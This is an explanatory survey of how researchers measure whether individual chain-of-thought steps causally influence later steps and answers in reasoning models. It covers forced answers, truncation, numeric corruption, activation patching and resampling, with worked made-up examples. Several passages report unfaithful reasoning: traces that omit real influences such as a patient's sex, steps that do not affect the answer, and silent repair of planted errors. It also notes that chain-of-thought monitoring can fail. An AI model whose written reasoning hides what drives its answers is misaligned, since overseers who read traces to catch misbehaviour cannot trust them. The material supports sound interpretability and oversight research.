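# Measuring Causal Influence Between Steps in a Model's Chain of Thought

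## What it means for one reasoning step to influence another

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers a question. The chain of thought it writes in response to one prompt is a trace. On a competition mathematics problem, a trace can contain hundreds of sentences of planning, calculation, doubt and checking. Researchers test whether each sentence helps produce the ones after it, as readers easily assume when a trace sounds like someone thinking aloud. They remove, change or regenerate part of the trace and measure what the model then writes or answers. Early experiments mostly treated a trace as a whole. Since 2025, several groups have measured the influence of individual sentences, but they define "influence" differently and their methods do not always identify the same sentences as influential.

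### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new logits from the longer text. Every token therefore depends on the prompt and on all the randomly drawn tokens before it.

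Because of those draws, the same prompt can lead to different traces and different answers. Most experimenters handle this by sampling many completions. Others remove the randomness by having the model always take the most probable token. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) did this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, so that only deleting a sentence could change the text after it.

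The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities and is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. A token with probability 0.44 contributes about −0.82. The closer a sentence's total is to zero, the more likely the model was to write it. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measure influence on this scale in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They delete a step and compute the log probability of the unchanged later text.

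Earlier text influences the current token through a mechanism called attention. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025 draft) describes attention, at its simplest, as a weighted sum. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, gives a weight to every token up to the current one, and adds up their representations in those proportions. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights, and the process repeats in each layer. A heavy weight on an earlier sentence indicates that the model is drawing information from it, but does not establish that the output would have been different without it. Some experimenters therefore block attention to a sentence and record how the model's predictions change, a method called attention suppression.

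Measuring influence between steps first requires deciding where one step ends and the next begins. Levy and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Thought Anchors*, reasoning that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine separate pieces of reasoning. Their twenty traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, split traces at blank lines instead, which still gave hundreds of steps per trace, and sometimes more than a thousand, when the model was in its long-reasoning mode. Wei and colleagues let the user choose the unit and also treat parts of the prompt and the final answer as units. A paragraph can contain one sentence that matters and several that don't, so figures such as the share of steps that matter are hard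 to compare across studies that divide traces differently.

### Interventions and how to score them

If traces containing a certain sentence tend to end in correct answers, the sentence may have helped, or easy questions may have led to both the sentence and the correct answers. To tell these apart, a researcher needs an intervention, which changes one thing from outside and then lets the process run as usual. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the total effect of a variable as the probability of each response when an external intervention sets the variable to a chosen value. In a trace, the variable is a step and its values are pieces of text. A researcher can delete the sentence, change a number in it or replace it with another sentence. They can also cut the trace at that point and have the model write the rest many times. This is called resampling, and each completion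 is a rollout. Replacement text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it there, and off-policy if it would not have. A strong reaction to off-policy text may come from the strangeness of the edit.

The usual way to compare the answers with and without a step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the possible answers, it is the sum of P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over every answer a. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

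Suppose that without a certain step the model splits 50/50 between two answers, and that with the step the split is 90/10. With P as the distribution without the step and Q as the one with it, the order that Bogdan and colleagues use, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The order matters, since exchanging P and Q gives 0.37. The number also has no sign. A step that moved the split to 10/90 would score the same 0.51 while pushing the model towards the other answer. Du and colleagues object to KL divergence partly for this reason, and partly because shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. They prefer a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage: the change in the probability of one chosen outcome once the step is there, compared with the model's average continuation from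 the same point. If the 50/50 split describes that average continuation, the step has an advantage of +0.4 for the first answer and −0.4 for the second.

### A short trace, taken apart

The trace below and the percentages that follow it are made up. The question is how many bottles remain in a warehouse that takes in 37 crates of 48 bottles and ships out 589 bottles.

1. Plan: find how many bottles came in, then subtract the ones that went out.
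2. First calculation: 37 × 48 = 1,776.
3. Second calculation: 1,776 − 589 = 1,187.
4. Check: 1,187 + 589 = 1,776, so the subtraction is right.

An experimenter shows the model various parts of this trace and makes it answer after each one without further reasoning. These answers are called forced answers.

| Steps the model sees | Forced answers equal to 1,187 |
|---|---|
| None, only the question | 5% |
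| 1 | 5% |
| 1, 2 | 60% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 99% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 99% |
| 1, 2, 4 (second calculation deleted) | 99% |
| 1, 3, 4 (first calculation deleted) | 99% |

The check is logically sound, and a person unsure of the subtraction would be right to rely on it. But it has no effect on the model's answer, which is 1,187 in 99% of cases with or without the check. Real traces also contain sentences like this, and they can't be identified by their wording. Du and colleagues describe two self-checks in one geometry solution. The first, about a possible error in the problem setup, did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second, about a possible error in the coordinates of a point A, led the model to find a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

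Deleting the second calculation changes nothing either, but here the reason is that the check also contains the number 1,187. Removing both lines lowers the share by 39 percentage points, to 60%. Either line is enough for the answer without the other, a situation called overdetermination. A test that removes one sentence at a time will therefore give both lines a score of zero, even though removing them together has a large effect.

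### What "influence" can mean

The first calculation in the invented trace can appear to have a large effect or almost none, depending on what the experimenter measures. If the experimenter changes 1,776 to 1,786 and lets the model continue, the model will probably write 1,786 − 589 = 1,197 and answer 1,197. This is the total effect of the change, including everything that passes through later steps. If the experimenter makes the same change but keeps the later lines as they were, the model still answers 1,187, since lines 3 and 4 both contain that number. The direct effect on the answer, which is the part that does not pass through the steps in between, is therefore close to zero. The direct effect on line 3 is large. No steps come between the two calculations, and changing 1,776 to 1,786 sharply lowers the log probability of "1,776 − 589".

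Total and direct effects can have opposite signs. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis, so its indirect effect is protective, and a study of the total effect alone could miss a biological harm. Pearl adds that outside simple linear systems, a direct effect depends on the values at which we hold the intermediate variables. In the bottles example, the first calculation has no direct effect on the forced answer when lines 3 and 4 are in place, but it raises the share of correct answers from 5% to 60% when both lines are removed.

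Levy and colleagues define influence as a direct effect on later steps instead of on the answer. One sentence influences a later one if removing the earlier sentence, while keeping every other preceding sentence intact, changes the meaning of what the model writes at the later position. Bogdan and colleagues resample from a sentence onwards, which captures the total effect because the model rewrites everything that follows.

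A step can also be necessary for a result without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. It is necessary if the result fails without it while the rest of the trace stands, and sufficient if it can produce the result when the rest gives little support. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) test for both in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* They test necessity by altering the numbers in one step and leaving the earlier steps alone. To test sufficiency, they corrupt the numbers in all the earlier steps, then compare the intact step with an altered one. In the bottle problem, one could change the result in line 3 to 1,178, leave the correct check in place, and see which number the model gives. Zhao and colleagues report examples of both outcomes. In one trace the model recovered the right answer from a correct self-check, and in another it gave a wrong answer despite a correct self-check. Both ideas also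 apply to a complete chain of thought. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a chain's sufficiency as the probability that imposing it yields the correct answer in cases where an alternative chain had led to a wrong one.

A causal claim can concern one fixed text or the range of texts the model might have written. Wei and colleagues distinguish claims about the model's internal workings, claims about distributions over possible traces, and claims about a single given trace, which they call local. The first calculation scores very differently on the last two. If we stop the trace after the plan and let the model continue a hundred times, it will calculate that 37 times 48 is 1,776 in nearly every rollout. Having the line already written therefore adds almost nothing to the chance of reaching 1,187, and its advantage is near zero. Bogdan and colleagues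 describe such calculations as predetermined, because the answer requires them but earlier sentences have already determined that the model will perform them. In the fixed trace, the same line strongly affects the wording of line 3. Both measurements are correct. The local one helps explain a text that a user already has, and the distributional one helps find the points where the model could have continued differently.

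### Influence, logical dependence and faithfulness

Logical dependence is a relation between statements, so anyone can check it without running a model. For example, the subtraction in line 3 gives the right number of bottles only if 1,776 is the right number to start from. Causal influence depends on whether a particular model would have written or answered something else had the earlier step been different. Du and colleagues describe a model evaluating a Boolean expression (a formula built from true and false) that it can solve from any point in its reasoning. Working out one part of the formula may be logically required, and a wrong value there might make the answer wrong, yet the step has zero advantage because the model was going to answer correctly anyway.

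A step can also influence a later step that does not logically depend on it. Levy and colleagues show a trace about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, in which the model at one point restates that each sprint is 60 metres. They tested the effect of removing each of four earlier sentences. Only removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step.", which contains no information about sprints, changed the restatement. Removing the sentence that gives the sprint length made no difference, perhaps because the length also appears in the question.

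A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. It can help produce the answer and still omit something else that influenced it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show this with a difficult medical diagnosis task in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They used only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the written reasoning could not have been a justification for an answer already reached. They then compared how often the model was right with and without a given fact about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the chains of thought almost never acknowledged either influence. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model may need written steps for one part of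 a task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, but process the patient's age in a single forward pass without writing about it. Because they compared rates, they could estimate the minimum share of correct responses affected but not identify which ones.

Conversely, a chain of thought could in principle be faithful even if none of its steps influenced the answer. A model could work out the answer internally before writing anything, then accurately describe how it did so.

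People who read traces to understand a model, or to catch misbehaviour as leading AI developers now do, have to decide which sentences to take seriously. If they judge by how sensible a sentence sounds, they may trust a safety check that didn't affect what the model did and miss the remark that did. Measurements of influence can correct that mistake, but they cannot by themselves reveal a cause that the trace doesn't mention.

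## Stopping the reasoning early and asking for the answer

The simplest use of forced answers is to check whether a model still gives the same answer when the end of its trace is missing. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues used this test to look for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled. They tested a 175-billion-parameter dialogue assistant whose chains of thought averaged only four sentences. They sampled 100 chains for each question on eight multiple-choice tasks, cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, and recorded how often the forced answer matched the answer from the complete chain.

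Each task's score is an "area over the curve". The curve shows how often the model's answer matches its final answer as it sees more of the chain, and the score is the area above it. The score is zero if the model gives its final answer from the outset, and it is larger when the model settles on that answer later in the chain.

| Task | Score when cutting the chain | Score when adding a mistake | Accuracy without and with the chain |
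|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59%, 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82%, 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88%, 90% |
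| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tasks. How much the answer depended on the chain had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest dependence score, yet reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point.

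For the scores in the third column, a separate model wrote a mistaken version of one sentence and the assistant continued from there. These scores ranked the tasks in almost the same order. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole chain with rows of dots to test whether the extra computation alone would improve the answers, but accuracy did not rise on any task. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the larger model could more often answer without reasoning.

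### From whole chains to single steps

These scores describe tasks. To score a single step, researchers compare neighbouring cuts:

1. Take a finished trace and cut it after sentence i.
2. Append the marker that ends the model's reasoning, then a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. Read off p(i), the probability the model now gives to the answer.
4. Subtract the value from the previous cut. The difference, p(i) − p(i−1), is the importance of sentence i.

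In the invented bottles trace, the plan scores zero, the first calculation 55 percentage points, the second calculation 39, and the check zero. The method takes little compute because the model generates only a short answer after each cut, not a whole new solution.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied this method to three open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The questions came from two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), a set of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). To make sure that reasoning had clearly helped, they kept only traces where the model failed without reasoning and its confidence rose by at least 0.5 over the whole trace.

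Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, confidence at most cuts was close to either its level with no reasoning or its level at the end. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Every trace has such a sentence, so its existence isn't evidence of an abrupt rise, but the rise there was typically 4.6 times the second-largest in the same trace. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. It often came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma's traces and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's.

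In many traces, the model made confident guesses before the boundary that it later dropped. After the boundary, its confidence never fell below the midpoint between its starting and final levels. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. Altering numbers in these steps disturbed the answer much less than altering numbers in earlier ones. Sentences opening with words like "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so the wording gives little sign of the change.

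In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a less orderly pattern when they forced an answer after every sentence in several Qwen3 models and in GPT-OSS-20B. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, but the rate varied widely by task. The model kept its first choice through the entire trace about 98% of the time when choosing a software tool, but only 19% of the time on problems with numeric answers. Many changes were brief. On numeric problems, Qwen3-4B switched answers and returned within three sentences about 3.4 times per trace. GPT-OSS-20B switched about 13 times per numeric trace, or two to three times when Datta and colleagues ignored changes that did not last. Scalena and colleagues may see a more orderly pattern in GPT-OSS-20B partly because they count a guess only when the model is confident in it.

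Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found even less early commitment. In experiments mainly on school arithmetic problems, the models settled fewer than 5% of their answers early in the chain. This finding fits the numeric results of Datta and colleagues better than it fits the title of their paper.

### Detecting the boundary and stopping there

If the steps after the boundary don't change the answer, a model could stop there and save computation. But finding the boundary by forcing answers requires generating the full trace first, then cutting it after every sentence. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations at the end of each sentence. The probes predict whether the model has no guess yet, a temporary guess or its final answer.

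The probes were trained only on MATH-500 traces. On held-out traces from that set, they detected the boundary when it occurred or shortly after in 92% of cases for gpt-oss-20b, 98% for Qwen3-14B and 62% for Gemma. On the other three sets of questions, detection rates ranged from 69% to 99%. So the activations contain a signal of commitment that generalizes from mathematics to logic and science questions.

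Ending the reasoning when the probe fired made traces up to 55% shorter, according to the paper's abstract, though its conclusion gives 35%. The 55% figure is the median across traces for Gemma on MATH-500. The loss of accuracy depends on how long one waits before stopping. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first "final answer" signal saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five such signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, early stopping saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

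In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer every 2,048 tokens and located the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. Between 54% and 64% of the model's thinking came after that point, depending on the problem set. Stopping there would by construction leave every answer unchanged, but nobody can identify the point until the trace is finished. A rule that stopped once three forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 9.2 percentage points, because the model often held an answer for a while and then revised it.

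A check that confirms the answer in one trace might therefore have overturned it in another. Forced answers can show that a check made no difference in that trace, but not that checking is useless. Lorup also trained the model on its own shortest correct solutions. The retrained model used about a third fewer tokens with nearly the same accuracy, and 86% of the reasoning it dropped came after the answer was fixed. But when both versions were allowed up to 80,000 tokens, the retrained model solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than the original.

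### What a jump in probability leaves out

Suppose the twelfth sentence of a trace picks a method that is sure to work, and the eightieth carries out the last calculation. Forced answers will probably be wrong until the calculations are done, so the eightieth sentence gets all the credit and the twelfth scores zero, even though the choice of method had already determined the result. Bogdan and colleagues give this as their reason for letting the model finish its reasoning after each cut instead of forcing an answer.

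The cue can also distort the result by pushing the model to commit to an answer it might have reconsidered, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge. A model may also copy an answer that the text has just stated. When Garcia gave models of around 7 billion parameters correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, they were almost never right. The effect faded with size, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. When a model tends to copy, a jump in probability may mark the sentence that states a result rather than the ones that produced it.

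But copying a declared answer cannot explain most of Lorup's findings. He searched the traces for explicit statements such as "the answer is", and only 5–11% of the thinking came after the model had stated its final answer for good. The forced answers had stopped changing much earlier.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used cuts to check a different measure of commitment. They studied nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. At each step they applied the model's output layer to its internal activations, a technique called the logit lens, to get the probability of the correct answer. They compared when this probability passed a threshold with when the answer appeared in the text. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% were what they call confabulated steps, in which the text continues but the probability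 barely changes.

To test whether such steps matter, Li and colleagues cut each trace at a confabulated step, forced an answer, and did the same at other places in the trace. Across 2,088 traces, cutting at the chosen step gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than cutting one or two steps away, and 7.8 points more often than cutting at random. They conclude that many of these steps are empty continuation. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because they chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer already had its highest probability. A cut there should do well whether or not the step contributed anything. The advantage over a nearby cut also disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, where the model may still have been working towards the answer.

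In a companion test, Li and colleagues left the trace whole instead of cutting it, and replaced the confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with a loss of about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step. This is better evidence that the model made little use of the confabulated steps. But the small loss from replacing other steps suggests that the model could do without most single steps when the rest of the trace remained, as one would expect if the traces were overdetermined.

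Li and colleagues' most surprising result was that cutting the reasoning at steps where the probability of the answer jumped, but the text showed no change of answer, improved accuracy. They had expected it to hurt, because they thought these steps contained hidden computation that the model still needed. They then used 73 traces that could be cut both just before and just after the jump, and compared each cut with one a step or two away. The cut before the jump changed accuracy by −0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the cut after it by +0.137. The difference between these effects was +0.164 (p = 0.027).

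Li and colleagues infer that the text after the jump is redundant, and that the model can often recover the answer even from the text before the jump. The results also fit a simpler interpretation, that the jump step supplies something the model needs to answer immediately. Under either interpretation, it remains unknown whether the model would have written an equivalent step anyway, or which earlier sentence led the model to that step. Li and colleagues say their framework measures timing, not a step's causal importance.

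## Altering a step and watching the answer's probability

A jump in the probability of the answer shows when the model became able to give it, but not which earlier text it relied on. A more direct test is to change the content of a step without removing it. If a model relies on the line "37 × 48 = 1,776", it should become less sure of the answer 1,187 when the 1,776 is changed to 1,778. Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes to compare whole tasks, and since late 2025 several groups have used small alterations to score single steps.

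### The True Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues published the True Thinking Score in October 2025 and extended their tests to larger models in 2026. They first force the model to answer from the complete trace. Then they cut the trace right after the step they want to score and measure the probability of that answer under four conditions. To alter a step, they add a random offset of at most 3, up or down, to its numbers.

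The table shows the four conditions for the check in the invented bottles trace, again with made-up probabilities.

| | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1–3 intact | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Lines 1–3 altered | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The top row measures necessity and the bottom row sufficiency. The score is half the sum of the two absolute differences:

½ × (|0.99 − 0.94| + |0.60 − 0.20|) = ½ × (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.225.

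A necessity test alone would give the check a score of 0.05, suggesting that it hardly matters. Zhao and colleagues' sufficiency test partly corrects for this overdetermination by showing that the check can supply 1,187 when the lines before it do not. They call this an "or" relation, in which either the step or its context is enough, as opposed to an "and" relation, in which the answer needs both.

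The averaging loses information, since a score of 0.225 could also come from effects of 0.45 and zero. Because the differences are absolute, a step that lowers the probability of the model's eventual answer scores as high as one that raises it by the same amount.

A more serious problem is that the score, like others based on forced answers, is low for a sentence in which the model picks the right method but hasn't yet done the calculations. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues find higher average scores later in the trace.

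### Most steps score low

The paper's first version covered three small reasoning models on competition mathematics, and the revision covers eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Most steps score low and a few score very high. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores at most 0.005, meaning the two effects total at most one percentage point. By this measure, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on the MATH problems were decorative. In the first version, about 12% of the Qwen model's self-checks and 21% of Nemotron-1.5B's fell below the same threshold.

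Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance. Testing the removal of many steps at once is useful because steps that look dispensable one at a time could still matter together. Zhao and colleagues also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on its own pruned traces, which made its reasoning substantially shorter without hurting performance.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the score corresponds to anything inside the model. They averaged the model's activations over steps scoring at least 0.9, subtracted the average over steps scoring zero, and called the result a "TrueThinking direction". They added this direction to the activations of altered steps the model had ignored, to see whether correct answers would become wrong. They also subtracted it from the activations of altered steps that had misled the model, to see whether the correct answer would return.

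Adding the direction made 14–60% of correct answers wrong, depending on the model and problem set, compared with 2–22% for a random direction. The reverse test is less convincing. Subtracting the direction restored 35–91% of answers, but a random direction restored 21–77%, and in one case the advantage was only six points. All these figures come from whichever layer worked best. In the first test, any wrong answer also counts as a success, even if it isn't the one the altered number implies, so some answers could have changed because the model was disrupted rather than because it used the step.

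The steering results do support combining the two effects. On MATH, a direction based on necessity alone flipped 10% and 42% of answers in two tests, whereas one based on the full score flipped 38% and 63%.

### Normalized Logit Difference Decay

The True Thinking Score uses probabilities, which barely move when a model is very confident. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use logits instead. Their measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), starts from the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds that of its best rival. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and compute the percentage of the margin that disappears:

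NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|.

If the margin is 6 with the clean chain and 3 with the corrupted one, the NLDD is 50%. If the model were choosing between only those two answers, the probability of the correct one would fall by less than five percentage points, from 0.998 to 0.953. An NLDD above 100% means that the model now favors a wrong answer, and a negative value means that the corruption made it more confident in the correct answer.

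Ye and colleagues first divide every margin by a constant S, the typical spread of that model's logits, to make models comparable. This doesn't change the result, because S appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancels. With S = 3, the margins in the example become 2 and 1, and the result is still 50%. The measure is comparable across models because it divides by the clean margin.

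Ye and colleagues tested three models on 100 examples each of three tasks: school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), logic puzzles about invented categories (PrOntoQA), and bracket matching (Dyck-n). A typical corruption changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", or "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". The table gives the mean NLDD, followed by the reasoning horizon, which is their name for the step with the highest average NLDD, not counting the first step.

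| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8 steps) | 96.7%, step 6 | 96.1%, step 5 | 61.5%, step 6 |
| PrOntoQA (16 steps) | 20.6%, step 16 | 84.3%, step 16 | −52.5%, step 11 |
| Dyck-n (12 steps) | 3.0%, step 11 | 9.5%, step 11 | 12.5%, step 9 |

The nine horizons in Ye and colleagues' table lie between 63% and 100% of the way through the chain. Only three fall within 70–85%, the range where Ye and colleagues conclude the horizon consistently lies. They also conclude that steps after the horizon have little or even harmful influence, but two of the horizons are at the last step, so no steps follow them.

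The deletion also makes individual scores ambiguous. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a low NLDD may mean that the model relies little on the step, or that the steps before it were already enough. A high score may partly reflect the loss of the later steps.

Gemma's negative score on PrOntoQA is the strangest result, because the model answered 99% of those puzzles correctly. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma's written reasoning is a rationalization that distracts it from an answer it has already computed. But a change of half the margin is a large influence in either direction. The corruption may also have helped the model reach the correct answer. In the paper's sample puzzle, Sam is a zumpus and the correct answer to "Is Sam a wumpus?" is "False". Adding "No wumpus is a zumpus" would make "False" easier to reach.

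### Edits with a predicted answer

A drop in confidence does not show that the model used the altered step's content, since any odd text might lower its confidence. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, address this by working out in advance which answer each edit should produce. Their problems are chains of two to six lookups among invented names. If the model replaces the name at one step with another, the facts in the prompt lead to a specific different answer, and only that answer counts as a success.

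They made the same change in two ways. First, they edited the name in the text and let the model continue. Second, they used activation patching, which leaves the text unchanged. They ran the model on a version of the problem where the step yields the other name, recorded its activations at that name, and inserted them at the same place in the original run.

For Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, and patching did so in 76.9%. Patching a random position instead of the step produced it in 11.3%. The gap between editing and patching was 20 points on two-step problems and about 7 on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model's computation depends on its stated steps, perhaps because the model reprocesses a transcript that the edit has made inconsistent.

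The gap could equally mean that patching understates the step's influence. The patch changes one layer, so the layers before it still carry the original name. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt, which the answer has to depend on, succeeded only 83% of the time. By these figures, patching a stated step succeeded about 93% as often, though the paper gives 96%.

Either way, the model used most of its stated steps, whereas Zhao and colleagues found many decorative ones. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In a lookup chain, each line supplies the value the next one needs, and the model has no reason to restate or check anything. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps, and patching succeeded in 68% of cases on two-step problems but only 30% on six-step ones.

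### What a low score shows

If a model's answer stays the same after a step is altered, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have read the step and corrected the error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning and let the model continue. In 55–78% of cases with three DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K, the reasoning ended in a wrong result but the final answer was correct. In one trace, the reasoning arrived at $20 and the final answer was $18, with no mention of a correction.

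The pattern persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the question and left the model only the corrupted reasoning. In at least some cases, then, the model must have drawn on the text around the error rather than solving the question again from scratch. If a model repairs a numerical alteration this way, the altered step would get a low True Thinking Score even though the model had processed that step.

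Models seem to repair planted errors more readily than their own. When the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's unedited reasoning went wrong on GSM8K, its final answer was right only about one time in nine. However, the model's own mistakes presumably occur on harder questions.

Reading the continuation does not reliably show whether the model ignored an altered step or corrected it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered a step, cut the trace there and let the model continue. They had an LLM judge label the cases where the error had not led to a wrong answer. The share it labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other far better, and they thought the model had ignored the error in many of the cases the judge labelled as corrections.

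Letting the model continue also gives it a chance to recover from the altered step, which forcing an answer does not. Ye and colleagues found that corrupting a GSM8K step removed nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's margin on average. When Jia and Mu let the same model continue after an altered GSM8K step, it reached a wrong answer only 12% of the time. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a high score based on forced answers does not necessarily mean that the error would have survived to the end of the trace.

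A model might also recognize the tampering and behave differently because of it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of such recognition in four large open-weight models. The models detected edits no better than chance without a warning that their reasoning might have been edited, and only modestly better than chance with one. The edits included deletions, paraphrases and irrelevant insertions but not altered numbers, and a model can repair an error without reporting it.

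The remaining explanation for a low score is that the same information is available elsewhere. The sufficiency test corrupts the earlier steps but leaves the question intact, and a capable model may recompute an easy result from the question. Jia and Mu's results with Gemma-2-9B fit this explanation. Numerical errors led to wrong answers in 4% of cases on GSM8K but in 65% on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems. But Zhao and colleagues found about as many low-scoring steps on AIME as on easier mathematics. Long AIME traces may contain more restatements and more early steps after which the model cannot yet answer.

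Researchers also disagree about how to score a step that is sufficient by itself. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests necessity by removing a step and sufficiency by showing the step alone. It lowers the overall score for sufficiency because such a step may only duplicate information, whereas the True Thinking Score rises with sufficiency. The check in the bottles trace would therefore gain credit under the True Thinking Score and lose it under the 2026 paper's measure, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

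### Steps without numbers

Some steps, such as "Let's try a different approach", contain no number to alter. Zhao and colleagues delete these steps instead, so their scores mix two interventions. Altering a calculation gives the model false information, whereas deleting a sentence only withholds information, which the model can often fill in. A low score for a verbal step is therefore not directly comparable to a low score for a calculation. The sufficiency test has a further weakness because it alters only the numbers in the earlier steps. If those steps are mostly words, they remain nearly intact and the test largely repeats the necessity test.

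A step can also contain irrelevant numbers. Jia and Mu found that altering numbers in logic and counting problems misled Gemma less often than altering the wording did, by 4 points on Boolean expressions and 8 on counting objects. They describe the numerical edits in these tasks as off-topic noise. In arithmetic, adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it.

Rewriting a step's words also has problems. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that inserted sentences mostly had effects near zero when the model would not have written them there. Even a natural replacement for a plan would reveal little unless the model also rewrote the calculations that follow it.

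## Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen sentence

In resampling, the model writes the new sentence and everything after it, including any calculations that a different plan requires, so the experimenter doesn't have to write replacement text.

### Resampling at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this for single tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question once, then listed up to ten tokens for each position in its answer, each with a probability of at least 5%. They put each of these tokens in place, sampled 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. They then weighted the answers by their probabilities to get a distribution of final answers for every position. A token is a forking token if replacing it with a likely alternative would drastically change this distribution.

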